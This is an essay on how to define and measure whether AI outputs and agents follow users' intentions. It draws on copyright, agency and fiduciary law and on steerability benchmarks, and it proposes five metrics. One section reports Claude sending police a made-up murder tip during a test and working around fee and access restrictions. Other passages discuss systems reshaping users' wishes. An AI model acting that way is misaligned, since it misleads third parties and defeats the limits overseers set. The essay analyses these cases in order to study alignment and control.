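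### What copyright's test could add

One useful habit that alignment researchers can still take from copyright law is distinguishing between wanting a result and determining it. In the timer example, satisfied passengers might well conclude that the car responds to them, and a company that measured only satisfaction could make the same mistake.

Copyright law also doesn't count effort. That rule transfers well to agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, often over many steps. Working for six hours and opening 400 webpages doesn't show that an agent did what the user wanted, though it may impress her.

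The most useful habit is to attribute a result element by element, as the U.S. Copyright Office did with the leaves and the lighting in "Rose Enigma". Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday for her sister's wedding. The agent books a flight that lands after the ceremony, and adds travel insurance. She chose the city and the day, the agent chose the time, and the insurance came from a box that the airline's website had already ticked. A single verdict on the booking would hide that the agent needs to get better both at working out when she has to arrive and at not accepting whatever a website suggests.

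### Why copyright is a poor model

Copyright exists to allocate rights. When a court decides whether a user controlled a picture enough to own it, it also decides whether everyone else may copy it. The Beijing Internet Court openly considered whether protection would encourage people to create with new tools. When an agent books the wrong flight, no one's right to copy is at stake. A threshold that balances artists' interests against the public's is therefore no guide to how much control a user should have over an agent, or a passenger over a self-driving car.

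Copyright also concerns expression, whereas a person who instructs an agent often cares mostly about a purpose. The woman wants to be at the wedding on time and may not care which airline takes her. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which platform, what to sell, which customers to target or how to reach them. A copyright lawyer would call the instruction an idea and attribute the rest to the agent, but an alignment researcher has to ask whether the agent's choices served the user's purpose and stayed within limits the user never stated, such as not defrauding the customers.

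Finally, courts usually apply copyright to finished works. A user can throw away a bad picture before anybody sees it, and what happened during drafting rarely matters afterwards. But an AI agent's intermediate steps may include purchases or messages to strangers, which the user can't undo by rejecting the final result.

These problems would get worse if developers used copyright's test as a training target. They would be rewarding a system only for letting the user's words determine the outcome, even when that meant braking in the middle lane.

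### Agents with authority to use their judgment

Other areas of law deal more directly with people who act for others. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, made an early case for using law to align AI with humans. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the field that has developed since and describe three approaches. Developers can design systems to comply with legal rules, teach them lawyers' methods of interpretation, or use legal relationships as a blueprint. Kolt and colleagues regard compliance with law as a "lower bound", so a system could comply and still not be fully aligned.

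Agency law is the most promising blueprint. It covers relationships in which one person, the principal, has another, the agent, act on her behalf and subject to her control, as a client does with a lawyer. The standard summary of the American rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars.

An agent's actual authority consists of express authority, which covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority, which covers what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to a specification in computer science, except that actual authority is expected to have gaps. In one example, an agent who has to send a package probably has authority to choose UPS over the Postal Service because there have been problems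 with the mail and the price is within the limit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an act is authorized only if the agent believed, on reasonable grounds, that the principal had allowed it.

Under agency law, an agent should thus exercise the kind of discretion that counts against a client in Judge Weis's transcription test. Kolt quotes the *Restatement*'s observation that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". The *Restatement* requires agents to infer reasonably what the principal wants and to make a reasonable effort to tell her facts she would want to know. Sometimes an agent must also ask for clarification, though Kolt notes that asking burdens the principal and can defeat the purpose of delegating.

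This handles the two awkward trips in the table better than copyright's test does. A chauffeur who stopped in the middle lane would exceed his authority even though he did exactly what his passenger said, because he could not reasonably believe she wanted that. A chauffeur who pulled into a rest stop unasked would probably be acting within his authority.

Authority is still not the same as alignment. A chauffeur who despises his passenger acts within his authority as long as he takes her where she asked to go. A devoted chauffeur who drives her to Mexico because he thinks she would love to see it is trying to do what she wants, but he has no authority to take her there. Under agency law, judges can decide from the circumstances whether an agent had authority. By contrast, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) points out that researchers did not know how to define an AI's "trying" mathematically,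 and that asking the system would not be enough because they could not be sure its answer was trustworthy.

Agency law also protects outsiders. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal can be bound by an act she never authorized if her words or conduct led someone else to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Suppose a manager introduces an assistant to a supplier as the person who handles her orders, and the assistant then orders far more paper than the manager wanted. The manager may have to pay for it. Christiano's definition covers the manager's wishes but not the supplier's position, and copyright's control test doesn't cover the supplier either.

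AI systems are not legal persons and do not owe legal duties, so for now these rules are only models for designing such systems. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing the rules (incentives, monitoring and penalties) will work well on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match.

### Reading an instruction like a contract

Courts have long had to interpret unclear words in contracts. They generally ask what a reasonable person in the circumstances would have taken the words to mean, rather than what one party privately had in mind. Lawyers disagree about how far to look beyond the text. Among the methods a developer could choose for a system that has to apply legal rules, Kolt and colleagues list textualism, which stays close to the words, and purposivism, which interprets them by their purpose. A car designed to follow textualism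 would brake on the highway, while purposivism would lead it to look for a restroom.

Such methods may be more useful for the long documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave than for prompts. Many people depend on these documents, so they should be read consistently, but Kolt and colleagues note that guidance on how to interpret a principle like "uphold fairness" has consisted of a few short scenarios. Somebody who types a prompt in ten seconds does not weigh each word, and a system that read it like a lease would often misunderstand what the person wanted.

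Contracts are also agreements between parties with separate interests, and courts often read an ambiguous term against the party who drafted it. A user drafts her own prompt, so this rule would favour the system's reading over hers. The rule would make more sense for a company's own document, where it would favour the user.

A builder who finds a gap in his contract can often take advantage of it, within the limits of good faith, but the rule for agents is stricter. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who writes that an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities in instructions to benefit himself or a third party without the principal's consent. A user would presumably want her AI system to follow the rule for agents.

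### Loyalty and care

DeMott's rule comes from fiduciary law, which applies to people trusted to act for others, such as trustees, company directors and agents. Two of their main duties are loyalty, which is about whose benefit they act for, and care, which is about how competently they act. Christiano similarly separated an assistant's motives from its knowledge and ability. A loyal trustee can be careless, just as an aligned assistant can buy the wrong fruit. Loyalty is therefore the closest thing in law to intent alignment, and it has no counterpart in copyright's test.

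*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) adds duties of good faith and candour, and places all four duties on the developer instead of the AI system. It argues that a company can face a conflict of loyalty when it lets measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape how its assistant treats users. The company can breach its duty even if no user is harmed. So the manufacturer of the car that drives to the restaurant would be at fault even if the passenger enjoyed her lunch. The manufacturer would have to eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or stop.

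With this approach, investigators can look at contracts and training targets instead of deciding whether a machine has motives. But they would be answering a somewhat different question, because if the training went wrong, even a perfectly loyal developer could produce a system that wasn't trying to do what users wanted.

A fiduciary serves people's interests, which may differ from their wishes. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals that would require AI systems to act strictly in the best interests of their users while avoiding wrongdoing. Gabriel warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that even a clearly expressed intention can be faulty. But a self-driving car that didn't stop at a shop because its passenger meant to buy cigarettes would be overriding her choice. Fiduciary duty could justify giving a person less control than she wants, so it can't replace a definition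 based on what she wants.

### A tip that nobody asked for

People who use agents may not even know the outcome, whereas the table's passengers at least knew where their cars had stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude, the company's AI model, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

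In one case Claude sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model, in an automated test, to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found out on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

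Nobody at Anthropic seems to have chosen the page, the task or the words of the tip, and nobody reviewed the tip before the model sent it. Applying copyright's standard would lead to the correct conclusion that no person controlled the tip's content. It would lead to the same conclusion about every harmless task the model invented, because Anthropic's test left the choice of task to the model. A person who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't choose which buttons it clicks either. People normally have little control over an agent's individual steps, so this lack of control can't distinguish the runs that go wrong.

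A strict textualist might even excuse the tip, because the list did not mention forms and, under a common rule of interpretation, omissions from a list are presumed to be deliberate. Another textualist could answer that a false tip to the police is destructive. Agency law doesn't depend on that argument, since no agent could reasonably believe that Anthropic wanted to give the police false information about a murder.

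It is harder to say whether the model was trying to do what Anthropic wanted. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic thought Claude had probably just been producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but said its view might change. If Anthropic is right, the tip was closer to carelessness than disloyalty.

Anthropic described most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. In such cases the instruction strongly influenced what the agent did, but the agent kept pursuing the task past limits that somebody else had set, such as a fee. Giving the instruction more weight would not have protected the people who set those limits.

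### Control as the power to step in

Control in agency law also includes a power that copyright's test does not measure. The *Restatement*, as quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, says that the principal's right of control presupposes that she can assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. She keeps this power even if she never uses it. The sleeping passenger did not help decide to pull into the rest stop, but she has control in this sense if she can wake up and tell the car to drive on. Anthropic had the power to stop its test, but did not know for ten weeks that there was any reason to use it.

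Alignment researchers have used "control" in another way. Christiano at first described his subject as part of "the AI control problem", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The problem was how to cope with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, and possible solutions included locking it in a very secure box. Christiano used "alignment" for the narrower approach of avoiding that difference altogether. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) instead treated controllability as part of alignment, listing it as one of four objectives along with robustness, interpretability and ethicality.

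The best reason to include control is that a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining alignment only as satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes their wishes until they comply. Suppose the car with the timer persuades the one passenger in ten who wanted to keep driving that she likes rest stops. Every passenger would then be satisfied, even though the car never took account of what any of them wanted. Christiano's definition is less exposed to this objection because it is about what the system tries to do, not whether people are satisfied. But it doesn't specify whether "what H wants" means what H wanted before or after the system started to influence her.

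The power to step in would not solve this problem, because a passenger who has come to like the stops has no reason to use it. The kind of control copyright requires would not solve it either, because the car could first persuade her to want the stops and then wait for her to ask for them.

It is therefore better to require the power to step in as a separate safeguard than to write it into the definition of intent alignment. A definition that required both good intent and control would exclude both a well-meaning system that nobody could stop and a badly motivated one that anybody could stop, though the first needs a way for people to intervene and the second needs different training. Keeping the requirements separate also helps when researchers can't tell whether a system is trying to do what its user wants, because they can still check whether the user can stop it. But *Impossibility Results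 in AI* adds that control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. For example, a passenger with full control of a self-driving car can still order it to stop in the middle lane.

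## How to measure whether an output follows from an intention

Someone who likes a picture may not have wanted that picture beforehand, so asking whether she is satisfied doesn't reveal what she intended. Somebody has to record her intention before she sees the output. Researchers can then measure three things. Obedience is whether the output matches the words of the instruction. Closeness is how near the output comes to a goal that the researchers know independently of those words. Satisfaction is whether the person approves of the result. A picture of a brass cowboy at dusk matches the seven-word prompt but is far from the crayon drawing the user had in mind, and she may be delighted with it anyway.

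### Why the record has to come first

People often fail to notice when somebody replaces what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each pick the better AI answer in twenty pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had picked a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

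These people had no stake in the answers. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people whose questionnaire answers on moral or political issues had been reversed did better, noticing a third to a half of the changes. But a user who looks at an output and says "yes, that's what I wanted" can still be sincere and wrong.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recorded people's intentions before an AI model wrote anything. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, list their reasons and write a paragraph. The model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these, and the participants edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

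The writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers who didn't know about the AI thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme views (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). The writers had mostly said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about the effect did not change how often they edited the text or preferred it.

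A person's own paragraph is an imperfect record of her opinion because some people write badly, and the AI version may have expressed some opinions better. That explanation is less plausible for a shift that the writers themselves objected to. But the participants had little at stake, and someone writing to her employer would presumably check the text more carefully.

In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues had the model write several paragraphs and automatically chose the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance. This roughly halved the shift towards extremity, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI version, from 58.9% to 48.8%. A developer who measured only satisfaction would therefore have chosen the old method, even though it shifted the text further towards extremity.

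One problem with recording the intention first is that people don't always have one. A participant in *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of texture design, remarked that "it is difficult to imagine the result until it is generated". *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) cites the criticism that generative AI also shapes the intentions it is supposed to carry out. A user who sees the brass cowboy may decide only then that she wants a desert. A sensible remedy is to let her revise the record at any time, but to count each revision only towards outputs made after it. The desert would then count as intended in the second picture, but as an accident in the first.

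The people or programs scoring an output also need to settle on their criteria before they see it. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), a language model writes the scoring criteria after seeing both the prompt and the picture. This helps it describe faults precisely, and the test keeps the main requirements the same for every system. But a scorer who has already seen a desert in the picture can easily come to think that the prompt implied one.

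### Trying to reproduce a picture

Steerability is how far a user can move a system's output towards a chosen goal by changing the input. Measuring it is difficult because researchers usually don't know the user's goal, and because a system may fail for the different reason that it can't make the picture at all. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two kinds of failure:

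shortfall = (best possible output − best the system can make) + (best the system can make − what the user gets)

The second bracket is the steerability gap. In the experiment that isolated it, an image model drew a picture from a random caption. A person then saw the picture without the caption and had five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. The first bracket was zero because the model had already made the picture. Using ten models, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 pictures, and other people judged the results.

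The judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The users' descriptions were often not the problem, since in 54% of cases judges thought the first prompt described the goal better than it described the picture the model made from it.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how much of the users' improvement came from steering. They had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures, and took the best result. This blind rewriting achieved 52% of the users' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 rewrites.

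This experiment is the best evidence so far on whether repeated prompting is like rolling dice, and it partly supports each side of Jason Allen's dispute. Much of what feels like steering comes from having more pictures to choose from, but people who could see the goal still did better than blind rewriting with the same number of tries. The experiment can't settle Allen's own case, because it tested five attempts, far fewer than his 624, and he also used the variations feature.

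Choosing among variations worked better than rewriting prompts. In a second experiment with 500 people and an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, some users wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose among their current picture and two suggested variations. When the researchers had optimized the variations for steering, the final picture was closer to the goal than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for users who rewrote their prompts. This fits the earlier calculation that choices convey much more when each one shapes the next set of pictures. Letting users pick the seed made no significant difference.

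The experiment measures closeness to a goal, even in its satisfaction ratings, which came from judges who imagined wanting the goal picture and getting the attempt instead. Reproducing a given picture is a much stricter task than most people set themselves. A parent who wants a robot cowboy for a birthday card would be happy with thousands of different cowboys. The models tested were all available by early 2025, and current ones would surely do better.

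The same approach gave no better results with text. Vafa and colleagues asked people to make language models turn one headline into another without using any words that appeared only in the target. Judges preferred the last attempt to the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

A user who asks for one change usually wants everything else to stay the same. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models keep the rest unchanged by scoring every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Simple formulas calculate these, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

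Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, but the model produces a text at 0.6 and 0.7. (These numbers are an illustration.) The method reports three figures:

- The steering error is the distance between the goal and the output, √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.
- Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. The text is 0.1 too easy and the user asked for a change of 0.4, so it is 0.25.
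- Side effects are the unrequested change as a share of all the change that took place, 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71.

Chang and colleagues tested models on 2,048 requests to rewrite texts. Llama 3.3 had the best median score for side effects, 0.718, which means the text changed in a direction about 46 degrees away from the one the user had asked for. The illustration is therefore typical of a good model at the time. Telling models to change nothing else did not solve the problem of side effects.

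When asked to make a text harder to read, the model also tended to make it more formal as a side effect. Llama 3.3's median steering error was 0.404 when the goal was to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when the goal was to move them in opposite directions. A test built from typical requests would partly miss this, because people ask for "more formal and longer" more often than "more formal but shorter". Chang and colleagues therefore sampled goals evenly, including the rare ones.

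This too measures closeness and doesn't take anyone's satisfaction into account. No people took part as users, and a template turned each goal into a request with words like "slightly" and "much", so the results don't show how well a person would have phrased it. The formulas are also crude, since a text can have long words and long sentences and still be easy to follow. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

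### Tests of obedience in 2026

Most tests of instruction following measure whether an output meets stated requirements. For text, these are commonly requirements that a program can check. IFEval, a 2023 test, has about 540 instructions with 25 kinds of requirement, such as length and capitalization, and the harder IFBench has 58 kinds, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). *IFHierBench* (2026) argues that such tests apply every requirement to the whole response, whereas real prompts often nest requirements, such as a list that must appear only in the second section. The number of instructions also matters, according to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026).

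Programs can also check pictures if they are simple enough. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Each prompt lists every requirement and forbids any other objects, so it leaves almost nothing unspecified. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 satisfied every requirement in 86.9% of 10,000 tasks. Its score fell from 97.7% on the simplest fifth of tasks to 65.7% on the most complex fifth. On a harder set of 720 tasks, the newer GPT-Image-2.5 had the highest score, 21.4%.

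Those totals are low partly because a picture fails if it breaks even one rule. Across the models tested on the harder set, pictures satisfied 95% of the requirements about colour and shape. They did much worse on relations between groups, passing only 31% of checks that two groups had the same number of objects.

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested realistic pictures with 801 prompts chosen to be difficult. One asks for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro got everything right in 23.9% of tasks, the best score for a dedicated image model, compared with 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. The order was reversed on the coloured shapes, where Nano Banana Pro scored only 4.6% on the harder set, so neither test supports a general claim about which model follows prompts better.

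An easy test can make following instructions look like a solved problem. *UltraText Bench* (2026) checks whether the words in a picture are the ones the user requested, and GPT-Image-2 scored 99.35 out of 100 on it.

The scoring can also be wrong. *EPIC* (2026) used a language model to recheck 227 pictures that an older test, GenEval, had marked as failures, and the model classified 190 of them as following the prompt. Hu and colleagues compared their automatic scores with people's answers to 365 questions and found 95.3% agreement.

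In another test, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 generated the pictures. This raised the score from 14.9% to 33.0%, with some of the largest gains on prompts that required a calculation. For example, one prompt called for 23 numbers that add up to 131 without listing them, and the rewriter can work them out. Rewriting made the user's stated requirements more likely to appear in the picture, although the U.S. Copyright Office counts it as a loss of control.

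Obedience and satisfaction also differed in these tests. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that drew the pictures by writing code, scored 40.5%, well above every dedicated image model. But on a ten-point scale for appearance, it scored 4.61, below GPT-Image-2.5's 5.51. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) asked 33 people which of five pictures best showed a requested time or fraction and, separately, which looked best given the rest of the prompt. They chose the new method's picture 91.2% of the time on the first question but 58.8% on the second.

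### Five quantities taken from the legal criteria

The five quantities below are an original proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set. They are based on criteria that courts and copyright offices have used, restated so that a researcher could count them. They leave out time spent and number of attempts, which are easy to inflate.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Legal criterion behind it |
|---|---|---|
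| Specified elements followed | The share of elements in the prompt that the output matches | How detailed the instructions were, and whether the system followed them |
| Gaps filled acceptably | The share of elements missing from the prompt that turn out in a way the user had recorded as acceptable | What the system added, such as the cat's breed |
| Change in output when the intent changes | How much more often a feature appears when the user asks for it than when she asks for the alternative | The Beijing court's comparison of pictures made with different prompts |
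| Progress per correction | The mismatches that a correction removes, minus those that a blind rewrite removes | Japan's distinction between revising in response to results and merely trying again |
| Elements the user can fix directly | The share of elements she can set herself and keep while the system changes the rest | Kashtanova's drawing and Keirsey's edits |

A test would work like this:

1. Before using the system, the user lists the elements she cares about and what would be acceptable for each.
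2. She writes a prompt, and the researcher notes which elements it mentions.
3. The system generates several outputs, and somebody else compares them with the list.
4. The user changes one element on the list and adjusts the prompt, and the system generates several more.
5. She makes corrections, recording what each one is meant to achieve before she sees the result.

Writing the list may change how she writes the prompt. Someone who has just written down "crayon" is much less likely to leave it out of the prompt, so the test would exaggerate how well ordinary users specify what they want. Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting the list a few days earlier, or by giving the user a goal picture, as Vafa and colleagues did.

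The change in output is the most important of the five for control because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the user had wanted something else. The human-contribution score by Xie and colleagues cannot make this comparison because its calculation doesn't include what the user wanted. The comparison also works for features that vary in degree. *HyperTransport* (2026) gave users a dial for how strongly a concept should appear in a picture. On one model, the dial's setting correlated with the concept's strength at 0.98, compared with at most 0.37 for prompting. Prompts could introduce a style but gave users poor control over its strength.

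Acceptable gap-filling, by contrast, matters mainly for alignment, which doesn't require control, so it should never be combined with the other four measures in a single score for control. None of the five measures shows what a system is trying to do.

The quantities depend on the list, too. A user could make a system appear to follow their intention closely by listing 20 easy elements like "has a hat". In a copyright dispute, someone would also have to separate the expression on the list from the ideas.

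### Two systems that please the same number of people

The numbers in this example are invented. A greeting-card company compares two image systems, Stock and Custom. Each customer lists ten elements but mentions only four of them in the prompt. Each element has two settings, one popular and one rare. For each element in the prompt, 80% of customers want the popular setting.

Stock always draws the popular setting, regardless of the prompt. Custom draws the requested setting 80% of the time, whether it is popular or rare.

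| Result | Stock | Custom |
|---|---|---|
| Customers satisfied with the first picture | 75% | 75% |
| Specified elements followed | 80% | 80% |
| Gaps filled acceptably | 70% | 70% |
| Change in output when the intent changes | 0 points | 60 points |
| Progress per correction | 0 elements | 0.6 elements |
| Elements the user can fix directly | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Both systems get 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.4 elements right on average, which helps explain why customers like them equally. A test that requires all four specified elements to be right would not distinguish them either. If the elements are independent, each system would pass for 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of customers.

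The difference between the systems appears when a customer changes her request. Suppose she first asks for a brown hat, the popular choice, and then for a white one. Custom draws a white hat 80% of the time when she asks for white and 20% of the time when she asks for brown, a difference of 60 percentage points. Stock draws a brown hat every time, so its difference is zero. With 100 runs for each request, the margin of error for Custom's difference would be about 11 points, so the company could easily tell the systems apart.

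The failures also affect different customers. With Stock, 59% of customers want at least one rare setting and will never get it, however they phrase the prompt. With Custom, 59% also get a picture with at least one specified element wrong, but these errors are random, could affect any customer, and can be corrected. If each correction removes 0.7 mismatches with Custom and 0.1 with Stock, and a blind rewrite removes 0.1 with either, three corrections cut the average number of mismatches from 2.6 to 0.5 with Custom but only to 2.3 with Stock. The company would miss this difference if it stopped its survey after the first picture.

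It could also have found the difference by sampling requests evenly, as Chang and colleagues did. If half of the test prompts asked for the rare setting, Stock would follow 50% of specified elements and Custom would still follow 80%. When tests include only what customers usually want, a system that produces the usual output regardless of the prompt appears to follow instructions.

### When a scale needs a cut-off

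A court has to decide whether Allen's picture has copyright. A percentage measuring his authorship wouldn't tell someone whether they may print the picture on a T-shirt. Courts and copyright offices can divide a work, as with "Rose Enigma", but they still have to decide yes or no for each part.

A researcher usually learns more from a scale than from a pass-or-fail verdict. Li and colleagues give each requirement both a verdict and partial credit. If one group of shapes has to be at least 20 pixels to the left of another and is only 15 pixels to the left, it fails but earns 0.75. Partial credit matters for training because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got only 2.8% of the tasks completely right. A reward for complete success would almost always have been zero, which would have given the model little to learn from. Training with partial credit raised its score to 28.3%.

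Using a pass mark can also change how models rank. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the image model Seedream 5.0 Pro beat GPT-Image-2.5 by 15.1 to 14.9 when only perfect pictures counted, but lost by 28.4 to 29.6 with partial credit. Reporting both scores takes no extra work and shows that the two models were about equally good.

However, optimizing for only one scale can make the other worse. When Chang and colleagues trained a model only to make the right amount of the requested change, its average side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.366. A model can avoid side effects by barely changing the text. When they trained it only to avoid side effects, these fell to 0.025, but miscalibration got about 50% worse.

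Deployment decisions need a cut-off because a company either releases a system or does not, and an agent either acts or stops to ask. The cut-off should depend on what a mistake costs. Suppose an agent has probability p of having understood the user, a mistake would cost her L, and answering a question would cost her c in time and annoyance. If her answer would settle the matter, the agent should act without asking only when

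(1 − p) × L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L.

If a question costs 10 pence and a badly chosen birthday card costs £2, the agent should act when it is more than 95% sure. For a non-refundable £400 flight, it must be more than 99.975% sure, so in practice it should nearly always ask.

High cut-offs also take many tests to verify. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 independent test runs with no failures, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. For the flight, it would need about 12,000. Few companies will test every kind of task that thoroughly, which is a good reason to let users check a purchase before it goes through.

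A company should set its cut-offs before it sees the results, just as a user should record her intention before she sees the picture. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever its system scored. It should also set a separate minimum for each quantity it cares about. If the card company required only that 70% of customers be satisfied, it could release either Stock or Custom. If it also required the output to change by at least 50 points when the customer's wishes change, it could not release Stock.
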